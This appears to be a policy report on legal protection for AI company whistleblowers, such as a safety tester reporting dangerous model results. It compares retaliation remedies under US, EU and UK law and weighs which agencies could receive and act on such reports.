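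In 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposed amendments to the bill of that name. Many of the dismissed cases involved employees of private subsidiaries of public companies. The AI bill could lead to similar dismissals, because it leaves out staff of outside testing firms and would apparently bring back the 90-day deadline that Congress dropped from Sarbanes-Oxley.

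Employers won almost 90% of the cases Moberly studied in which OSHA considered the employer's reasons, according to Compliance Week. He concluded that OSHA wasn't properly applying a burden of proof designed to favour employees. He may be right, but employers would also win most of these cases if most of the claims were weak.

An audit provides more direct evidence of weak procedure. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined 75 cases. All but one came from the OSHA region that includes California, according to Whistleblower Network News. The auditors picked 60 cases at random from 2010 to 2018, and a former investigator who had accused the office of failing whistleblowers supplied the other 15.

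They found at least one fault in 72 of the 75 cases. In 40 cases, investigators hadn't done enough to find or contact witnesses, and in 54 their supervisors hadn't reviewed the work properly. Investigators missed the legal time limit in 88% of cases, by 634 days on average. With that delay, a complaint under AIR21, which has a 60-day limit, would have taken almost two years.

The auditors found no evidence that OSHA favoured employers or pressed investigators to close cases, and couldn't tell whether better investigations would have changed the results. The region's investigators had about twice the national caseload. A 2015 audit of three other regions found incomplete work in only 18% of cases. Since employees rarely win anywhere in the country, careless investigation can't be the main reason they lose. Narrow legal conditions probably matter more, at least if judges still apply them as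 strictly as Moberly found.

OSHA has become slower. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the average inquiry took 150 days in a 2010 audit, 238 days in a 2015 audit, and 279 days in early 2020. In fiscal 2025 OSHA sent special teams to clear old cases, and the average age of its open inquiries fell from 187 days to 151. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the time to a decision, because those cases were still open. Appeals add more time. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that Labor Department judges took about nine months in fiscal 2007 and that the review board above them took from 30 days to over five years.

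OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes a plan to move 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower statutes to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The new office would receive 38 of the 114 posts and about 30% of the complaints, so the workload per person would barely change. An AI statute would probably go there too, and its first cases could arrive while the office was still being set up.

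### John Barnett's case against Boeing

In January 2017 John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint under AIR21 alleging that the company had punished him for raising safety problems. Boeing denied it. The statute gave OSHA 60 days to investigate, but Wilson and colleagues report that the inquiry took nearly four years, until the end of 2020. The case then went to a Labor Department judge, and about three more years passed before Barnett's deposition. He died by suicide in March 2024, on what would have been the third day of the deposition. He had spent seven years on the case without reaching a hearing, and nobody can know how much the delay contributed to his death.

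A statutory deadline did not help Barnett because OSHA faced no penalty for missing it. Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees sue if their complaint is still undecided after 180 days, and under that rule he could have gone to court in the summer of 2017. The 11% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases that moved to court suggest that employees use this right when they have it. The AI WPA includes the same right.

A court case can also take many years. Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, sued and still had no final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal. But going to court lets an employee escape a stalled inquiry, demand the company's documents and put the facts to a jury, provided she can pay a lawyer or find one who will wait to be paid.

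Congress doesn't appear to have changed AIR21's procedure after Barnett's death, or given aviation workers a way to take their complaints to court. OSHA's effort to clear old cases is the most relevant change since then, although the agency doesn't present it as a response to what happened to him.

### Winning a case and preventing retaliation

None of these figures shows how often the law prevents retaliation. OSHA might reject most complaints because companies fear the law and leave employees with strong claims alone, so the complaints it receives are mostly weak. It might also reject most complaints because the legal conditions are narrow, even if companies retaliate freely.

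To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what share of people who report a problem suffer retaliation, with and without legal protection. The 57–67% retaliation rate in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* doesn't help much, because it comes mostly from famous cases and isn't broken down by legal protection. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, found that over 90% of retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank in an eight-year period involved internal reports. This suggests that protection has to work when an employee first complains to a manager, but the figure doesn't include internal reports that didn't lead to retaliation, so it doesn't help much either.

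Some Boeing employees spoke out despite fear of retaliation. Wilson and colleagues write that ten more did so publicly after the death of a second whistleblower, Joshua Dean. They take this as a sign that protection was inadequate, since these employees had known of hazards but had not spoken publicly before. Speaking may also be easier when others are doing it and reporters are paying attention, but a tester who is the only person to have seen a result has no colleagues to speak alongside.

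### When half the pay is equity

Leading AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or similar instruments, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An engineer earning the self-reported median of about $557,000 a year at Anthropic receives 44–57% of it in equity and the rest, about $240,000 to $312,000, in cash.

Suppose she is out of work for two years and wins double back pay under the AI WPA:

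| | Two years' pay | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $0.48 million to $0.62 million | $0.96 million to $1.25 million |
| Cash and equity | $1.11 million | $2.23 million |

The dispute over the meaning of "back pay" is therefore worth $1 million or more to her, before interest. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets her recover vested equity, and perhaps unvested equity too, but they say the case law is limited. They point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options aren't "wages". A company's lawyers would cite that case, though it wouldn't bind a judge applying the AI WPA because it concerned California's Labor Code rather than federal back pay.

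If the company's value rises during the case, the award also depends on which date the court uses to price the shares. Suppose a dismissed employee lost $250,000 of stock a year and the share price tripled before judgment. If the court used the price at her dismissal, she would receive a third of what the shares are now worth, or two-thirds once back pay is doubled. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose adds "equity or equity-like compensation" to back pay but sets no date for pricing it.

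Doubling the award also punishes the company. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, it replaces punitive damages, which are much harder for an employee to win. But the punishment is mild for a company of this size. If AI staff did as well as employees do under Sarbanes-Oxley, about one in five would win or settle. Even if each received the full $2.23 million, the company would pay an average of about $446,000 per complaint, less than it pays one engineer in a year. It would also face legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of having to hand over internal emails, which may worry executives more than the award does.

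### Visas, arbitration and a small industry

A foreign engineer who is fired for reporting a danger can lose her right to stay in the United States as well as her pay. Gitau and colleagues write that many people who might report safety problems hold work visas such as the H-1B, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. A worker who loses an H-1B job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave the country. AIR21 also gives OSHA 60 days to investigate a retaliation complaint, but OSHA usually takes longer. The engineer could therefore have to leave the country, and lose years of progress towards permanent residence, before an investigator has interviewed her manager.

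Forbidding companies to use a worker's visa against her would help if a manager threatened to withdraw sponsorship. It would do much less after a dismissal, because losing the job ends her status without any further action by the company.

An employee who has signed a forced arbitration clause must take her dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so there is no jury and usually no public record. Colleagues may never learn of similar complaints against the same manager. Luskin notes that the AI WPA would make such clauses unenforceable for claims brought under it. Only Congress can do this reliably, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that restrict arbitration. A tester relying on California's statutes might therefore have to arbitrate even though the state gave her a right to sue.

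Statutes can do little to protect a whistleblower's reputation. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their managers often know one another from moving between companies. The AI WPA forbids blacklisting, but a recruiter who hears that a candidate is "difficult" and doesn't call back leaves almost no evidence. The bill also protects whistleblowers mainly against the employer they worked for, so it might not cover a rival that refused to hire them. Ganz and Koch propose protecting job applicants and compensating whistleblowers for future losses, which would at least let a court assign a monetary value to the damage.

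A company can also harm someone's reputation while she still works there. Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta, reported problems with fatigue and training. The airline sent her to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed bipolar disorder, and she couldn't fly for two years. In December 2020 a Labor Department judge awarded her $500,000 in compensatory damages under AIR21. The award compensated her, but her colleagues had already had years to see what happened to a pilot who complained. An AI company could have a similar effect by taking away a tester's access to unreleased models, so that she kept her job but couldn't do her work.

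### OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive

OpenAI's safety executive had opposed a planned "adult mode" before her dismissal in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation.

A third possibility is that a colleague made a real complaint about the executive, and the company responded more harshly because she had become inconvenient. The contributing-factor test suits such cases because she wouldn't have to show that anyone invented the accusation. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other executives who faced similar accusations, and who in the company knew about her objections when it opened the inquiry.

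Some of that evidence concerns the private affairs of other employees, so it is unlikely to become public without a lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues worry about what the remaining staff will conclude from this. Their worry is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true, because her former colleagues can't check it either and may think it safer to keep quiet.

### Comparing the proposed remedies

Advocates have proposed several additions to the AI WPA's double back pay. These additions differ in how early they would help a whistleblower and in how well they have been tested under other laws.

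| Remedy | Precedent | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Interim reinstatement | AIR21, Sarbanes-Oxley and federal mine safety law | Income during the case |
| 90-day presumption | California's SB 497 | An assumption of retaliation if punishment soon follows a report |
| Explicit equity recovery | Court awards for lost stock in some employment disputes | Roughly double the award |
| Temporary immigration status | The POWER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed | Time to stay and pursue the case |
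| Fines of up to 1% of revenue | Its proponents cite none | Up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion |
| Criminal liability for managers | California, Oklahoma and one federal offence | A personal risk for the person who decides |
| Legal defence grants | An existing charitable programme | Help before any ruling |

Interim reinstatement would help a dismissed employee most, since it keeps her salary going while the case continues. The AIR21 procedure that the AI WPA adopts already lets OSHA order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, although Gitau and colleagues write as if the AI WPA offered relief only to employees who win. Such orders can be hard to enforce. Proskauer, a law firm, describes a case in which OSHA ordered an employer in October 2022 to rehire two analysts immediately. The employer refused, and a federal court in New Jersey held that it had no power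 to enforce the order. The analysts eventually gave up the OSHA case to sue over their dismissal.

Congress could prevent a repeat by stating that federal courts must enforce these orders. It could also allow earlier reinstatement. Under the Mine Act, which protects miners who report safety hazards, the government can obtain temporary reinstatement by showing that a complaint isn't frivolous. Gitau and colleagues cite that act and a California law that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for an injunction. An AI company might reasonably object to restoring a dismissed employee's access to its models during the dispute. The court could let the company return her to the payroll without that access, as long as her shares kept vesting and her visa sponsorship continued.

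The 90-day presumption copies California's SB 497, under which retaliation is presumed if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. The employer can rebut this with evidence of another reason. The presumption would have helped the OpenAI executive if the law had protected her objections. But it adds less than it seems to, because close timing can already be enough to get a complaint past OSHA's first stage. A company could also wait out the 90 days before dismissing someone, so a statute should say that a later dismissal can still be retaliation.

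A safety tester whose job is to report dangers may make a protected report every week, so any decision to demote or dismiss her would fall within 90 days of one and trigger the presumption. The company would have to justify every such decision, even when the tester is bad at the job. Limiting the presumption to reports made through a formal channel or to the government would avoid this, and the ordinary contributing-factor test would still apply to other reports.

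If the law explicitly allowed whistleblowers to recover lost equity, the engineer would know before she reported roughly what she could recover. Such a rule has few drawbacks, because courts might allow the recovery anyway and a company that doesn't retaliate would pay nothing. But it wouldn't deter a large company. Gitau and colleagues mention one that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, and the $2.23 million award in the example is less than 0.04% of that.

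The POWER Act has never become law, so it is a weaker precedent for temporary immigration status than supporters suggest. Under the wording that Gitau and colleagues adapt from it, a worker who made a credible showing of retaliation could stay and work for up to two years, and could renew that status while her complaint was pending. Ganz and Koch would instead require reasonable cause to believe that the conduct she reported had occurred. The first version suits a 60-day limit better, because a finding about the conduct could come months too late. It would tempt some people to file a complaint just to stay, but they would need documents showing that they had made a report and that their employer had then acted against them.

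*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests S visas instead. Congress created these visas for informants who help with criminal and terrorism cases, and a law enforcement agency has to request one. They would do little for a tester whose company had committed no crime.

Fines tied to revenue would most change how a company weighs retaliation. The proposal would let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, over 22 times the engineer's award. Ganz and Koch would ideally have the fine go to the injured employee, which could turn an ordinary dismissal dispute into a $50 million claim. The company would then probably fight far harder and settle less often, and most complainants who succeed now do so through settlements.

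An AI company could also challenge a retaliation fine set by the Labor Department as unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whom the SEC accuses of fraud is entitled to a jury before paying civil penalties, and the company could argue that the same applies to retaliation fines. The fine would be easier to defend and less likely to discourage settlements if a federal court imposed it, and only for repeated or deliberate retaliation.

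The manager who retaliates doesn't pay the award, and personal liability addresses this. Gitau and colleagues propose up to a year in prison for someone who wilfully retaliates, and up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since most serious reports under the AI WPA would concern such a danger, the heavier penalty would usually apply. Federal law already allows up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime, but it wouldn't cover retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

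Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope that the threat alone would deter managers. It might deter some, but a prosecutor would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the one employees already struggle to meet. Their proposed civil fine for individuals would be a weak deterrent, because its $10,000 maximum is less than a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Sarbanes-Oxley offers a more practical model, because section 806 forbids retaliation by a company's officers and employees as well as by the company. Managers who could be sued personally have a reason to seek advice before they dismiss a critic.

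Legal defence grants are the only remedy here that needs no legislation, and AIWI already offers them to AI whistleblowers. The AI WPA would make a losing company pay the employee's legal costs, but only after the case ends, and Barnett's had lasted seven years without a hearing. A grant could pay for a lawyer in the weeks when an employee can most damage her own case, for example by missing the 90-day deadline or signing away her claim in return for severance pay. It can't replace two years of an engineer's income, and a charity has to find new money for every case.

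## Who receives the report and what they can do with it

Even if the tester keeps her job, her report will do little good unless the person who receives it can understand the evidence, keep it secret and do something about the model. Most anti-retaliation statutes list the people an employee may tell and leave those people to decide what happens next. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with the power to act matters as much as protection from retaliation.

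### Reporting security weaknesses in rail, trucking and chemicals

LawAI recommends that any federal AI bill create a formal reporting process, and cites US rail and trucking law as precedents. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a process for anyone to report security problems in either industry. People can report a problem without alleging that anyone broke a law. The department must consider the information and take appropriate steps, and it must acknowledge the report if the sender gives a name. Its Transportation Security Administration takes these reports by post, by phone and online.

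That agency can act on a report because it inspects railways and can order them to tighten security. But the statutes set no deadline for the agency to act and don't entitle the person who reported to hear the outcome. Under similar rules, an AI tester who heard nothing for a month wouldn't know whether officials were examining the model or had lost her report.

A 2014 law gave workers at high-risk chemical plants a similar route. The plants had to guard dangerous chemicals against theft and attack, and employees and contractors could report violations to the same department, which had to keep their identities confidential. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. After that, a worker could still report a broken fence to the department, but officials could no longer fine the plant or order repairs. An AI reporting office would have the same problem if Congress created it without giving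 any agency power over developers.

### How the nuclear regulator handles an allegation

The nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a much fuller procedure, set out for its staff in *Management of Allegations* (2024). An allegation is an unverified claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in work the NRC regulates. The NRC accepts allegations without any minimum of seriousness or proof, so a worker can report a weak safeguard without naming a broken rule. The regulator's engineers, rather than the worker, then decide whether the concern is serious. Acceptance doesn't guarantee the worker legal protection, however, because section 211 still requires an alleged violation.

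Any NRC employee can receive an allegation and must pass it promptly to an allegation coordinator. Staff accept anonymous reports but prefer a name so they can ask questions and reply. They refuse to hear anything off the record. If a worker wants to discuss classified information, staff remind the worker of the rules for sending it and, if the setting isn't secure, arrange another way to receive it. If an AI office worked similarly, a tester could call to say that she had found a serious biological danger, then hand over the transcripts in a secure room.

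The coordinator checks with the worker that the NRC understood her concern, and NRC staff normally send an acknowledgement letter within 30 days. A review board of managers and other staff then decides what to do. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, the board can order an inspection or investigation, ask the company to examine the problem, refer it to another agency or take no action. If the public may be in immediate danger, the NRC asks the company to investigate and correct the problem at once. The NRC aims to resolve simpler concerns within six months. It then sends the worker its conclusions, and she can respond.

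Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learn a whistleblower's name only if they need it, and the board that reviews her allegation generally doesn't use it. The inspectors who check the allegation normally don't know who made it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. They write up their findings without mentioning that anyone complained, and they need a senior official's approval to tell the company that an allegation prompted the visit.

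The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can investigate a complaint without exposing who made it, partly because it keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. A manager who sees an inspector looking at a pump can't tell whether somebody complained about it. No US agency routinely inspects AI developers, so a company asked about one biological test would infer that someone had talked, and perhaps who. An AI regulator would protect its sources better if it asked every developer for test records at regular intervals, because it could then request the results a whistleblower had reported along with the company's other records.

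The NRC tells workers from the start that it can't always keep their names secret. It may have to release a name, for example, to protect public safety, obey a court or inform Congress. It also has to disclose a worker's identity to investigate a claim of retaliation against her, so it normally won't investigate one if she insists on secrecy.

The NRC also cannot give the worker back her job or pay. It can penalise the company, but she must file her own claim with the Labor Department within 180 days. The NRC may offer mediation, which aims for a settlement within 90 days of both sides agreeing to take part, but the Labor Department's deadline keeps running. If they settle, the NRC generally drops its inquiry into the retaliation. The settlement may satisfy the worker, but her colleagues never learn whether the company broke the rules.

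The most serious criticism of the NRC is that it often sends allegations back to the company. In 2007 it received a warning that guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It asked the plant's operator to investigate, and the operator found no evidence. Months later a television station broadcast a guard's video of his colleagues asleep. POGO, a watchdog group, told the NRC that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management, and that the NRC should use its power to summon witnesses and demand documents.

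Asking the company makes sense when managers may not know about a fault and can fix it quickly. But the tester's managers saw her results before the release, so an AI office would need to repeat the test itself or have someone independent do it.

### What the EU directive requires of recipients

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and requires each member state to designate authorities to take external reports. It encourages people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and they don't fear retaliation, but they may go straight to an authority. Either recipient must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority can take up to six months in justified cases.

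Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a worker who claims retaliation has to show that she made a protected report and suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified reasons. This is easier for the worker than the American contributing-factor test, which requires her to offer some evidence linking the report to the harm. But the directive doesn't require the employer to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, as the American test does. It also leaves much of the detail on remedies to member states, so the same dismissal could lead to very different awards in Ireland and France.

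The directive covers only certain fields of EU law. Reports about breaches of the AI Act didn't automatically qualify until 2 August 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), although some qualified earlier because they also concerned matters such as product safety or privacy. Like many American statutes, the directive requires only a reasonable belief.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says the protection covers people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. A tester in San Francisco can report to Brussels but has to rely on American law if her company punishes her. That law would help her very little, because California's statutes and the federal trade secret immunity cover disclosures to American authorities. Sending transcripts to a European official could therefore expose her to dismissal and a lawsuit. AIWI suggests that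 the SEC's rules might protect her if the company had misled its shareholders, but she would need to follow a separate procedure.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI, which gave some advice on the tool's policies, calls it the world's first reporting channel specialising in AI.

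The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

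The office promises to meet nearly the same deadlines as the directive, and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. Three months is a reasonable wait for feedback on an accounting problem, but if the tester reported on the day of the release, the model could be on sale for all that time before she heard what the office had done.

Two other EU channels would help her less. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, and that complainants must identify themselves. A separate channel accepts these complaints, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model.

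Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, 3% would be $150 million, or 150 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission may also interview company staff and cut off a product's access to the EU market. The power to cut off market access matters most to the tester, because a fine wouldn't repair the safeguard.

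The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations of models, while another, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

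No public information links any of these requests to a whistleblower. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what happened to them, so outsiders can't yet check whether it keeps its promises of secrecy and follow-up. Uuk also describes an open letter objecting that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Insiders are among the few people who could show that such a declaration is false.

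The office may struggle to check the reports it receives. Its enforcement unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan, and AsiaOne reported that the office was adding 38. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes. If it received 100 serious reports a year and each took one specialist two weeks, the work would occupy between four and five specialists full time. The office could manage that, but only if it can hire people who understand both models and biology.

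### The tester's report under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

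The tester therefore has grounds for a report in Europe that she may lack in America. The Commission counts biological incidents among systemic risks, according to AsiaOne. If the model's safeguards are easy to defeat and the company releases it in the EU anyway, she has reasonable grounds to suspect that the company failed to mitigate such a risk. She doesn't need a separate law protecting reports of dangers that break no law, because the danger is evidence of a breach.

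The act doesn't say how much help with a weapon is too much, so the company could reply that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable. The employee's best evidence would be the company's own documents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, asks them to set in advance the level of risk they will accept. If her results exceeded that level, the company would find it hard to call this a difference of opinion.

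The duties apply to models on the EU market, so a European tester would have a weaker claim if the company released the model only in America or kept it for internal use. The engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face attack would have the same problem if the agents in her test ran on an unreleased model. But the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, which would help a tester who wanted to report a few days before a European launch.

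### Who could act on a report in the United States

For a tester in California, the most obvious recipient is the state's attorney general. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, who can sue a developer for breaking the act. The attorney general's office runs a general whistleblower hotline and can demand documents. But it employs mainly lawyers and would have to borrow model testers and biologists to assess the tester's evidence. If the model's release complied with the company's safety framework, SB 53 would give the office no power to withdraw the model.

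California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It also receives confidential summaries of how developers assess the risks of using their models internally. It could compare an employee's account with what her company had told the state. However, SB 53's danger clause doesn't list the office among its protected recipients. A tester who wrote only to the office might have no protection unless she was also reporting a violation of law. The office can pass information to other parts of government, but only the attorney general can seek penalties.

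Congressional committees can question executives and demand documents whether or not anyone has broken a law, which helps someone reporting a lawful danger. But Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few congressional staff could judge a biological test. Members also differ in how carefully they handle secrets. A committee could pressure a company within days, but Congress would have to pass a law to force a model off the market.

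The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the technical skill that the others lack. Its staff test models for biological and cyber dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release, and doesn't appear to have a public channel for company staff. If an official there believed the tester, he could ask her company for another test, but the company could refuse. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which should include CAISI, but the AI WPA might not protect reports made there.

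LawAI suggested that reports could go to whichever agency collected safety information from developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump had revoked the order behind that reporting scheme in January 2025, so there is now less reason to send reports to the bureau.

The Pentagon may soon know more than any other recipient of reports. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal that would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

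Companies, not staff, would file these reports, but an employee who knew that a certification was false could report that specific lie. She might be able to sue under the False Claims Act if the lie had helped the company get paid. The bill also treats insiders as a security threat, so Congress should make clear that a protected disclosure isn't an incident the company has to report. Otherwise a company could cite its security duties to justify searching for the whistleblower.

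### Prescribed persons and the AI Security Institute in the UK

British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a report is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 introduced this rule, which applies even if no one has broken a law. The tester would therefore have a good claim if she worked in London and told her employer.

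A worker reporting outside the company would normally go to a "prescribed person", an officially listed body that covers particular subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the concern falls within that body's subjects and that the information is substantially true, which is a stricter test than for an internal report. Prescribed persons must generally publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive and what they did about them, but the law doesn't require them to investigate every disclosure.

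No body on the list has general responsibility for advanced AI. The closest fit for the tester may be the Health and Safety Executive, whose entry includes dangers to the public from work activities. It regulates laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so it has relevant biological expertise, and it can order an employer to stop a dangerous activity. No one has tested whether it could use that power to stop the release of an AI model. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but they would have to ask someone else to examine the evidence.

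The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would understand her results much better. But it has no statutory power over developers and isn't on the list of prescribed persons, so she would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures if she went to it directly. The government could fix this by adding the institute to the list, but the institute would still depend on developers' cooperation for access to their models.

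| Recipient | Legal authority | Technical staff | Secure intake | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Enforces SB 53 | Mainly lawyers | General hotline | Can demand documents and sue for penalties |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Collects incident reports under SB 53 | Emergency and cybersecurity staff | Incident reporting system | Can alert other agencies |
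| Congress | Broad power to investigate | Few AI specialists | Varies between offices | Can demand evidence and pass laws |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Model testers | No known public channel for staff | Can only advise and ask |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act | Specialist unit and 60 outside experts | Anonymous two-way inbox | Can test, fine and restrict models |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Prescribed person for work-related dangers | Biologists, but no known AI testing unit | Takes confidential concerns | Can stop dangerous work, but untested for AI |
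| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory powers | Model testers | No known public channel for staff | Can only advise and ask |

### One specialist office or several recipients

In both the US and the UK, the bodies best able to understand the tester's evidence can't compel her company to act, and the bodies with legal powers would struggle to understand it. A specialist office could combine expertise with access to legal powers, much as the SEC's whistleblower office passes tips to enforcement staff in the same agency. An AI insider told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be extremely valuable if people were certain they were allowed to use it.

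One office can also keep reports secret more easily. If the tester sends her transcripts to a state official, a senator and a federal agency, three staffs have to protect them on three computer systems. A single office could use one secure system and a few cleared specialists.

But an office that works closely with a few companies can start to see problems the way those companies do. It needs their cooperation to test models, and its experts may have worked for them or hope to. POGO reported a widespread belief among nuclear guards that the NRC was in the industry's pocket. Such a belief can stop people from reporting even if it's unfair.

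Political pressure could be worse for AI than for nuclear power, because governments are buying the models and competing to lead the industry. Vincent writes that the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies in May 2026, during a bitter dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon ran the only reporting office, staff might expect it to treat its suppliers leniently and a company it had fallen out with harshly. The AI Office faces pressure from abroad. AsiaOne reports that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. If one office is the only lawful recipient, a hostile appointee or a budget cut can block all reports.

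Spreading the same evidence among several recipients would reduce that risk, but most of them couldn't judge it, and each might assume another was handling it. Giving them different jobs would be safer. The specialist office could hold and test the technical evidence, while an attorney general, an inspector general or a congressional committee received only a short summary. Those who received the summary wouldn't need to understand the biology to ask whether the office had repeated the test, what it had found and why the model was still on sale.

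The tester would need to be able to contact them without the office's permission. Otherwise the office could block complaints about itself, as happened when an intelligence employee waited months for guidance from the agency head the employee had complained about. Fixed deadlines would help too. Ganz and Koch want agencies to acknowledge reports, give substantive feedback within a set period and publish anonymised figures. For a model already on sale, the first useful deadline would be a few days to decide whether the danger was urgent. A full answer could follow later.
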